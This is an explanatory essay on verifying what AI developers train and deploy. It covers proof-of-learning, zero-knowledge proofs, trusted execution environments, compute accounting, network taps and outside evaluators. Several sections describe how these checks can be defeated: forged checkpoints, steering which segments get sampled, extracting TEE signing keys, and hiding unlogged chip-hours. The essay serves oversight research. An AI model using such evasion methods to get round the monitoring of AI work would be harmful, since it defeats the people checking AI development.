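During training, developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a crash. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using these copies as evidence. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. The developer keeps a checkpoint every so many steps, along with the settings and a list of the batches used in between. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps that follow it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two are close enough, the verifier accepts that segment. Checking a sample of segments takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

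The verifier must allow some tolerance when comparing weights because two honest runs on the same data don't produce identical ones. Computers round the numbers they store, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, split a long sum into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Using different chips or software also changes the result. Each error is tiny, but training carries it into every later step, so the verifier can replay only short segments.

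Forgers can exploit that tolerance. Jia and colleagues had ownership disputes in mind, where a thief claims to have trained a stolen model. They argued that faking the record would take at least as much computing as training the model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped design the method, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it can take much less. Another team had already forged checkpoints so close together that every gap fell within the tolerance. Fang and colleagues found that a verifier could defeat this attack by replaying shorter segments with a smaller tolerance. They then built attacks that needed less computing and worked under many settings.

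The rule for choosing which segments to check was also a weakness. To save computing, Jia and colleagues suggested checking the largest changes in each pass through the data, since they expected forgeries to contain big jumps. A forger who knows this rule can steer the verifier towards segments that will pass. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably robust version would require a much better understanding of how deep learning finds its solutions.

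*SciCheck* (2026) takes that choice away from the forger. At the end of each pass through the data, the person training the model hashes the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The draw uses a random value that did not exist before then, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. The trainer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest. (Developers of large language models often go through most of their data only about once, so they would have to commit more often than this to save any disk space.)

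Random checks will usually expose a largely invented run but miss a brief departure from the declared one. If a trainer faked 5% of the segments, sixty random checks would include at least one fake about 95% of the time. If the trainer faked only one segment in a thousand, sixty checks would find it about 6% of the time.

### Checking which data went in

A dishonest developer may have plenty of computing power and want to hide what it trained on, such as pirated books or text about writing cyberattacks. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the task of ruling this out proof-of-training-data. It is harder than proof-of-learning because someone who steals a model wants to avoid the cost of training, while a dishonest developer might spend more on a false record than it spent on the real run.

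In Choi and colleagues' method, the developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and the checkpoints. The developer must also commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Otherwise, it could start a fake run from weights close to the finished model.

The verifier then relies on the fact that, for a while, a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen in training. For each segment, the verifier measures how much better a checkpoint predicts the segment's text than unseen text. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, this advantage peaked at the checkpoint right after the segment and then faded. The pattern was clearer in the largest Pythia model tested than in the smallest, which is encouraging for using the test on larger models.

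The same test puts an upper bound on how much of the declared text the developer could have skipped. The verifier measures how much the advantage rises between two checkpoints for declared and unseen passages, then finds the value that 10% of the unseen passages fall below. If the developer had skipped the whole segment, about 10% of its passages should fall below that value too. If only 1% do, the developer could have skipped at most about a tenth of the segment.

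These tests can add as little as 1.3% to the original run's computing, so the verifier can apply them to every segment and replay only the suspicious ones. Replaying everything would be infeasible because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a government would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

Because the tests save work this way, the verifier will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents. One pirated novel among millions of web pages could go unnoticed, and so could a small amount of poisoned text. The verifier must also see the weights and the data, which few developers would show to a rival government. Choi and colleagues present their tests as an opening proposal for others to try to break, and do not prove that the tests withstand every attack.

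### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer keep its data and weights secret, and the verifier would not have to allow for small numerical differences. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs work for neural networks. The developer first converts the weights to whole numbers, because the proofs require exact arithmetic. It then publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the calculation, and keeps every intermediate value. The verifier sends the developer random numbers as challenges. If any step was wrong, the developer has almost no chance of answering every challenge consistently.

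Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which comes down to very long sums. To check a sum of about a billion terms, the developer and verifier go through 30 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the developer replies with a short formula, and the number of terms halves. For operations that are awkward to express as sums, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each pair of input and output values appears in a table fixed in advance. In practice, a hash function usually supplies the random numbers, so the developer can write the proof once and anyone can check it later.

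Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one is slow. The developer has to account for every intermediate value, and AI chips are designed for low-precision arithmetic, not the exact arithmetic that proofs need. One system used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total to prove a single fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, so it had to handle the layers one at a time.

The table gives some of the largest examples so far. Most of the figures come from the survey by Xia and colleagues, and the last two come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The teams used different hardware and settings, so the times are only roughly comparable.

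| What the developer proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over a prompt of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes |
| A generated answer | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | About a second for every 53 tokens |
| One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on to the model | 13 billion parameters | About 4 minutes |
| One step of full training | VGG-11, a small image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
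| A score on a text of 512 tokens (main operations only) | 13 billion parameters | About 2 minutes |

A company called Attestable produced the Gemma 4 result on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At that speed, a proof could keep up with a conversation. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that by 12 August 2026 Attestable had not declared which proof system it used, so outsiders could not examine the system's soundness. This is a serious gap because the method's main attraction is that nobody has to trust the company.

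Proving that a fine-tuning run happened as claimed is barely practical. At four minutes per proof, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself, proving a job of 10,000 steps would occupy one GPU for about a month. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step in its own tests, which would shorten that to two to four days. A frontier run would take far longer to prove because it has many more steps, uses a much larger model, and changes all of the weights.

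A valid proof can still mislead. Xia and colleagues describe how a provider can keep a model's declared design and size but choose weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. The provider can then produce a valid proof for every answer. A customer is protected from this only if someone has tested the exact weights in the commitment.

Liang and colleagues test the finished model instead of verifying the training run. The developer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This order ensures that the developer can't have trained the model on the questions, whereas a signature on a score can't rule that out. The auditor has to reveal the questions, so it needs new ones for the next model. Although the paper's title includes "proof of training", the method gives no evidence of what data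 or how much computing the developer used.

### A plan for frontier training runs

Proving every step of a frontier run would be hopelessly expensive. By one earlier estimate, it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that the developer could record everything and prove only a sample:

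1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the model.
2. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate values in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes in a chain.
3. A device that belongs to the auditor copies the traffic between servers and hashes it.
4. The auditor picks steps to check. The developer re-runs them and proves, without showing the values, that they match its own hashes and the auditor's recordings.

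The plan includes the auditor's device because a developer could otherwise invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The plan also covers the arithmetic the chips actually performed, including rounding, whereas existing proofs cover a copy of the model that uses whole numbers.

Checking a training run by repeating some of its steps requires each repeated step to give exactly the same result. Software can keep additions in the same order, but this slows the chips. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s, it slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Including a small allowance for hashing, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Storage is a smaller problem. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes, so keeping them for the last 100 steps requires 81 terabytes,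 which is modest for a cluster that trains a model of that size.

They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around the middle of 2029, whereas special verification chips would take six to ten years. But they list 13 open problems, some of them large. For example, developers often split each layer of a model across several chips, and the existing settings that make this repeatable cut communication speed by 64% to 89%, so somebody would have to write new software. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Leading developers rely increasingly on both reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts designs, so the first version would cover only part of how they build their strongest models.

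### What a chip's signed statement covers

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are available now and cost much less. A developer starts a protected virtual machine, a walled-off computer inside a server. The processor hashes the software and settings as they load and signs the result with a key held in the hardware. The GPU signs a statement about its own configuration. The verifier checks that both signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the hashes match the expected ones.

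These statements describe how the machine started, but the verifier still has to find out what the software does. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a protected machine can send data anywhere its software allows. Someone trustworthy must therefore read the code and publish the hash of the approved version. The security blog Unmitigated Risk cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of respondents named checking such statements as their main difficulty with the technology.

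*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the signed statement to cover the job the software ran as well as the software itself, a technique called property attestation. The software hashes the inputs, runs the job, hashes the outputs and puts all the hashes into the signed statement. A developer could use this to show that it had produced certain weights by fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset, or that a model had earned a certain test score. The verifier doesn't need to see the data or the weights.

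Training data is often too large for protected memory, so it sits on an ordinary disk where the server's owner could swap files. The training program also reads it in random order. PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes into a total that doesn't depend on their order. Replacing a record would change the total. Because the software measures every record it feeds to the model, the statement also helps show that the developer used no other data in that job. But a fine-tuning job starts from an existing model, so the verifier needs a chain of statements going back to the initial random weights.

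PAL\*M added less than 11% to the running time of common operations on an Intel processor with an H100. The protection itself also slows the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs with protection on and off, on a server with eight B200 chips. Generating answers slowed by about 1% to 3% with good settings and by 30% to 40% with poor ones. Training models of just over 40 billion parameters slowed by 10% to 13%. Calculation inside the chips ran at almost full speed, and nearly all the extra training time came from encrypting the traffic between chips.

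The largest model Asad and Grunseid ran on a single server had 397 billion parameters. They did not measure jobs that span several servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research group FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 specialists, describes today's TEEs as generally unsuitable for the largest frontier models, whose weights fill several terabytes. The eight B200s together have less than 1.5 terabytes of usable memory.

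### Phones that refuse unlogged servers

Apple already combines TEEs with a public log. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production version of the server software in a transparency log. Before a phone sends anything, it requests a signed measurement of the server's software. If the measurement doesn't match the log, the phone won't communicate with the server. Apple also gives researchers a virtual copy of the system so they can check its claims.

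This is probably the closest equivalent in AI to Chrome's rule on unlogged certificates. An Apple engineer who wanted to spy on users could still release a malicious version, but would have to put it where outside researchers could find it. Apple could impose the rule easily because it controls both the phones and the servers. Most AI companies reach their users through browsers and other firms' software, so they would need those firms to enforce a similar rule. The rule covers only the software that handles a request, so it gives no evidence of how Apple trained the model.

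Running the log in a TEE doesn't by itself make it safe. Shiina and colleagues describe an operator that runs two genuine copies of the log software, records events in one, and shows users the other. Both copies pass every check. To prevent this, each log in their design creates its own key, and the AI service shows users which key belongs to the log it writes to. They used the design to record all user data that an AI agent sent outside the protected machine, which added about 0.4% to the time per task.

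### TEE.fail and the owner of the building

All this evidence depends on the keys inside the chips staying secret. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract its signing keys with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of a similar set-up at around $170,000. The researchers took keys from Intel machines with fully trusted status, meaning they had every security update, and could then sign statements for machines with no protection. They also got AI workloads running outside any TEE to pass Nvidia's attestation check.

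Much as in the DigiNotar hack, whoever holds the key can sign false statements that pass every check. But a chip maker that learns a processor's key has been stolen can reject only that processor, whereas browser makers had to stop trusting every DigiNotar certificate.

But the chip maker may never learn of the theft, and a single undetected stolen key is enough to sign statements for any number of machines. DigiNotar had at least some reason to look for rogue certificates because it was the victim of its intruder, whereas a developer that extracts a key from its own server has no reason to report it. A public log of the statements would not help much either, because only the party that wrote a false entry could recognise it as false.

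Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are out of scope, meaning they never designed the protection to withstand someone who can handle the hardware. PAL\*M also excludes them. This is reasonable for most customers. A hospital that rents a protected machine from a large cloud company is mainly worried about hackers and other tenants, because the company guards the building and would lose a lot of business if its staff tampered with servers. Chuang and colleagues therefore advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

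A regulator checking a developer's own data centre can't follow that advice, because the developer being checked is also the cloud provider. A developer or a state can choose the technicians and work on a server in private for as long as it likes. Software updates won't solve the problem either, since Intel has indicated that none can repair the memory encryption in its current processors.

TEE evidence is therefore stronger when the developer rents its chips, because faking it would take help from the cloud company, which has its own reputation to protect and might be in another country. Where the developer owns the building, an independent party could guard the machines and publish a list of the processors inside, and verifiers could reject statements from any others. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are introducing such lists. Inspectors could also put servers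 in tamper-evident enclosures. According to FAR.AI's report, signed statements from inside the data centre are probably not enough against a state without outside measurements, such as power use.

### Re-running a sample of answers

Someone who has a copy of the declared weights can check a model's answers without trusting the provider's chips. The provider records each request and answer, along with the settings and random seed. The checker picks some requests at random, reruns them on the declared weights, and compares the results with the recorded answers. This takes little computing because the number of picks needed hardly depends on how many requests the provider has answered. If another model wrote 1% of the answers, 300 random picks would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

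Rounding can also change a model's answer. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. For this reason, *VeriLLM* (2025) treats exact checking across different hardware as infeasible. A checker can instead feed the recorded answer back into the model and score how unlikely it is under the model, as *API-TAIL* does. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to generate a new one token by token.

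*TOPLOC* makes the comparison more sensitive by using the model's internal calculations. The provider's software records small fingerprints of these calculations as the model generates text. Another provider can later repeat the calculations in a fraction of the original time and compare fingerprints, which are designed to tolerate rounding differences. If the model or prompt was changed, the fingerprints don't match. Xia and colleagues class this as statistical evidence because it lacks the mathematical guarantee of a zero-knowledge proof.

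A checker that almost never finds anything wrong can also save money by approving answers without looking, a problem *VeriLLM* calls the verifier's dilemma. Whoever pays the checkers could test them by slipping in a few false answers. Access to the weights is again a harder problem, because only the developer's staff and outsiders it lets in can check a closed model's answers.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set out to build a way of signing outputs that would make them "attributable to a specific set of model weights" (quoted in *AViD Workshop 2026*). It had started the project by 2 April 2026. On 19 October, it announced a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic now also signs all its internal token traffic, and this signing has exposed one very rare and harmless fault. It has changed the project's name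 from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thinks that several techniques could give enough assurance.

This is useful progress, since most of the other methods have been tried only in laboratories. But Anthropic built the system to protect the integrity of its own outputs against intruders, rogue employees and faulty machines, and Anthropic itself does the verifying. Customers and regulators need to check Anthropic's claims, and it has not announced any signature that they can check. It could publish a commitment to the weights that evaluators tested and let an outsider draw the samples. The independent evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to embed in the company would be well placed to draw them.

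The outsider would need to sample from a complete record, because a provider that had substituted a cheaper model for some requests could leave those requests out. Customers can guard against this by sampling from the answers they received. When a developer uses a model only internally, no customer has the answers, so an outside checker has to rely on whatever records the developer hands over.

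## Training runs and deployments that nobody logs

Signatures can't reveal a training run that a developer keeps out of its records. Some researchers therefore conclude that neither labels nor signed evidence will work without inspectors who can enter data centres, count chips and talk to staff. A developer can easily leave a run out of a log, but the run itself needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and usually hundreds of people, which are hard to hide from somebody in the building. Signed evidence needs guards anyway, because an owner who is alone with a server can extract its keys. A default rule like the browsers' also doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

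### Why it is harder to prove a negative

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it has to let others look everywhere the capability might be. Harack and colleagues compare this to proof by exhaustion in logic, which means listing every possible case and ruling out each one. Searching this thoroughly is possible in a single data centre, but hardly possible across a whole country.

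Not every rule requires such a search. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, separate rules by what a verifier has to check. If a company must serve the model it advertises, the verifier only has to check the work the company declares. If a treaty caps the number of chips a state may own, the verifier only has to look for undeclared chips. A ban on certain kinds of training is much more demanding. The verifier then has to establish that:

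- the declared work happened as described
- the declared work was allowed
- the known chips did nothing else of any size
- there are no large groups of unknown chips

Anyone who wants to cheat will evade whichever of these checks is weakest, so even excellent checks on declared training runs are little help if nobody is looking for a second, undeclared data centre.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

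Compute accounting is meant to make the list of possible cases finite. The verifier lists every chip, matches its hours to declared work, and asks the developer to explain any unmatched hours.

A developer with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If its declared training, experiments and service to customers account for 96% of them, the other 4% is 864,000 chip-hours, equal to 400 chips running the whole time.

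Baker and colleagues put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and say developers commonly reach around half of a chip's peak speed in training. At half the peak speed, the unexplained hours would allow about 3 × 10^24 operations. This is 3% of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and about a third of the 10^25 threshold above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

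The remainder is therefore too small to train a frontier model from scratch, but it is enough for a lot of retraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a chip very similar to the H100. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took only about 147,000 more. The 864,000 unexplained hours would be enough to repeat that second step almost six times. A developer could use them to remove an existing model's safeguards or make it better at cyberattacks.

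The same percentage of hours could hide a larger run in a bigger cluster. With about 320,000 chips, 4% of a quarter's hours would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations. Counting only training operations may also understate the danger. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the developer lets the model reason for longer or make many attempts at each question. Those figures are illustrative, but the remainder in the example is three times the lower figure.

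### Honest reasons for missing hours

An honest developer could easily have the same 4% remainder. Baker and colleagues describe a method that estimates how many hours the declared work should have taken if the developer used its chips efficiently. If the verifier assumes 50% of peak speed and the developer manages only 48%, 4% of the hours will be unexplained.

But if the developer secretly reaches 55% efficiency, it finishes the declared work early and can hide about 9% of its hours without leaving an unexplained remainder. A careful verifier will therefore assume a high efficiency and get more false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest offering technical help to developers that fall short of the assumed level.

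A second estimate, from power meters, is rough because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the type of work, the cooling and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. A third method compares the pattern of power use over time with the one expected from the declared job.

The distribution of the missing hours across chips may be more informative than the total. If every chip is missing about 4% of its hours, the likely cause is inefficiency. If the records list 400 chips as idle but those chips have been drawing full power for three months, an inspector should go and look at them.

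None of this covers chips that are missing from the list. Verifiers could track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. A state that secretly makes its own chips would escape that check, although Harack and colleagues note that it couldn't use money and engineers committed to known factories for hidden ones.

### Network taps and random challenges

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes a monitoring system for rival states such as the US and China. It takes record-keeping out of the developer's hands and works roughly like this:

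1. Engineers put taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. A tap hashes all the traffic and sends the hashes, but not the traffic, to the verifier.
2. The data centre's operator receives an identical copy of the hashes and recalculates them from its own data. This confirms that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
3. The operator keeps the original data, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it exactly.
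4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into isolated computers inside its own data centre.
5. Those computers repeat the calculation, compare the result with the recorded one, check it against the agreed rules and release a very short verdict.

Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same chip. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control experts spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

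The design therefore relies on several chains of trust. At least three sets of computers repeat the calculation: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Their results must all match before a verdict leaves the room. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

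Guards and cameras monitor who enters the building and which devices they touch. Sensors monitor for radio or sound signals that could carry data past the taps. Cankaya aims to keep hidden channels below about a thousand bits per second and doesn't expect to stop every leak.

A developer can leave a job out of its own log, but it can't stop a tap from recording the traffic that the job sends across the boundary. A job that stays inside the boundary is harder to catch. As an optional check, the verifier could fill a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then ask for random pieces of it back to confirm that the data is still there.

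Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. Taps at the boundary of a few hundred chips might be enough to monitor a model that answers customers. Training is harder to monitor because chips in a large run exchange far more data, so engineers would need a much wider boundary or faster taps. Taps also can't record anything in a building that the verifier doesn't know about.

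### What 300 checks can find

The verifier can save effort by checking a small random sample of the recorded work, as with re-running a model's answers. If a share p of the work is illicit, one check misses it with probability 1 − p, so the verifier finds at least one case in n checks with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of recorded work that is illicit | Random checks | Chance of finding some |
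|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

The formula holds only if inspectors always recognise illicit work when they check it. If they recognise it only half the time, the 95% in the second row falls to 78%.

Repeating audits helps the verifier. A developer that keeps its illicit work down to 0.1% will probably pass one audit of 300 checks, but its chance of passing every monthly audit for a year is about 3%.

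Cankaya takes the condition for deterrence from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A company has no financial reason to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught is greater than the expected gain. If a hidden run is worth $1 billion to a company and the chance of detection is 95%, the penalty has to be more than about $1.05 billion. If the chance is 26%, it has to be almost $3.9 billion. SB 53's fines are far below both amounts.

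Losing access to new chips or to a large market might deter a company from hiding a training run or deployment. States are harder to deter because they could gain a military advantage that lasts after others discover the violation.

### Telling errors from cheating

A check can also fail by accident. Cankaya mentions cosmic rays that flip a bit and software that misjudges an unusual case. Detection loses much of its deterrent effect if developers can blame every failure on a fault, but treating every fault as a violation will soon make the agreement collapse.

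Suppose one honest record in 1,000 fails for technical reasons. An honest developer then has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks, so a single failure is weak evidence of cheating. If the verifier accuses only after three failures, it would wrongly accuse an honest developer in about one of every 280 audits, but it would catch a developer with 1% illicit work only 64% of the time. With 1,000 checks and a threshold of five, it would accuse honest developers about as rarely and catch the cheat more than 98% of the time. Paying for more checks can therefore remove much of the uncertainty, as long as the two sides measure the normal error rate before the agreement starts and a cheat can't make its violations look like ordinary faults.

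The parties need to agree in advance on what happens after a failed check. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could ask the developer to switch off some of its chips during the investigation.

Iraq shows how a rule that treats missing evidence as proof of guilt can go badly wrong when somebody has another reason for secrecy. Harack and colleagues cite research that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would reveal how his security forces protected him. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but no stockpiles were found after the US-led invasion in 2003. AI developers have several other reasons for secrecy, so a treaty should give them a way to address suspicions of unlogged training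 or deployment without exposing everything else.

### Six layers against a capable state

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification because they don't expect any one method to be reliable enough. Each layer could in principle check a state's declared and undeclared work without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Owners or suppliers may break them, and replacing chips is expensive |
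| Network taps | Separate devices copy data that passes between chips | Engineers still have to solve several problems |
| Power meters and other sensors | Verifiers compare total chip use with declared work | Smaller jobs fit inside the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Verifiers look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie well |
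| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it 87.5% of the time. The human layers are probably not independent, though, because a state that gives the work to a small, loyal and isolated team weakens whistleblowing, interviews and spying at once.

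Still, governments could start using the human layers soon, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Under their fairly practical plan for whistleblowers, all relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, so the employer couldn't tell from a visit who had reported something.

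Ansari is more pessimistic about controls on models in use. *Beyond Training* rates 20 of them, including usage records, output filters and customer identity checks. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial products. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 inadequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and the other three only partly effective: attestation by trusted execution environments (TEEs), cryptographic signing of a model's requests to use tools, and limits on how fast customers can send requests.

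Ansari's ratings are one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. Ansari mostly rates products that companies already sell, while Baker and colleagues describe what states could build, so the two don't contradict each other. Most of the products work only if whoever runs the platform cooperates, and a state with its own data centre can switch them off. A tap that a foreign inspector had installed and was watching would be harder to switch off, so Ansari's result mostly supports using inspectors.

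### Who could refuse unlogged work

Unlike a website certificate, a secretly trained model doesn't need anyone's acceptance to be useful. The best time to refuse a developer may therefore be earlier, when it needs something from somebody else.

Hardware could enforce limits on how AI chips are used. Designers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which are secure devices attached to AI chips. These would read the data entering and leaving the chip and compare it with the declared use. Earlier versions of the proposal put more emphasis on tamper-proof servers that would not run forbidden work. A simpler option is a chip that slows down unless it regularly receives a signed licence.

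A locked chip would work even for a model that never leaves the company. But the chip's owner has a strong incentive to break the lock, and older chips don't have one. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Whoever controls the licences could also shut down a rival's AI industry, so the proposals require several parties to approve any shutdown.

Chip makers could refuse to sell to a developer that fails an audit, which would require no new technology. This threat is serious because developers keep buying new chips, but it doesn't affect the chips they already have and would matter less to a state with its own chip factories.

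Cloud providers are well placed to refuse customers who rent chips, because they know who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. But some of the largest cloud providers also develop frontier models, and a provider is unlikely to refuse its own work. Other developers are building their own data centres.

Business customers can refuse to buy a model without signed test results, but they have no say over what the developer runs for itself. Within their own territory, regulators can require a developer to list its chips, let inspectors in and explain any chip hours it hasn't accounted for. They can also punish a refusal without proof that a hidden run took place.

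### Open weights

All of these controls are weakest for models whose weights anyone can download. Once somebody has a copy, they can run it on their own computer without asking a cloud provider or a regulator. Ansari notes that such a computer has no shared monitoring. The owner can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, which often takes little compute.

Refusing models that lack signed evidence still works in a few places. A model hub could require signed test results before it publishes a model, and a cloud provider could require them before it hosts one. Serving a very large model to millions of people takes many chips, so inspectors could probably find an unapproved service of that size, but they would not find one person using the model to plan an attack. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months, and admit that a frontier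 model may be dangerous even at a smaller scale.

Open weights make one part of verification easier, because any researcher can test the exact file that everyone else has without relying on the developer's access rules or signature. Tests before release are especially important for open weights, because a later revocation can't take back the copies.

### Inspectors already inside AI companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to assess the risks from AI agents inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to those models' raw reasoning.

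In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. They have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety-relevant information, such as commercially sensitive details of its computing and training, so it shows evaluators more than it shows the public. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

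Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November and had much wider access and better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers if it did and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. The second review agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

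Critics doubt that this is real oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. The November review suggests that METR is willing to disagree in public, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a report it disliked, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

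OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope makes it especially hard to check that nothing has been left out, since a hidden project would probably fall outside it.

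Political agreements and legislation are also making outside audits more common. Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

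An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework could miss an unlogged run. Auditors could start looking for one in chip invoices and electricity bills. The chip makers and power companies have their own copies, so a developer that left a data centre off its list would also have to get its suppliers to lie.
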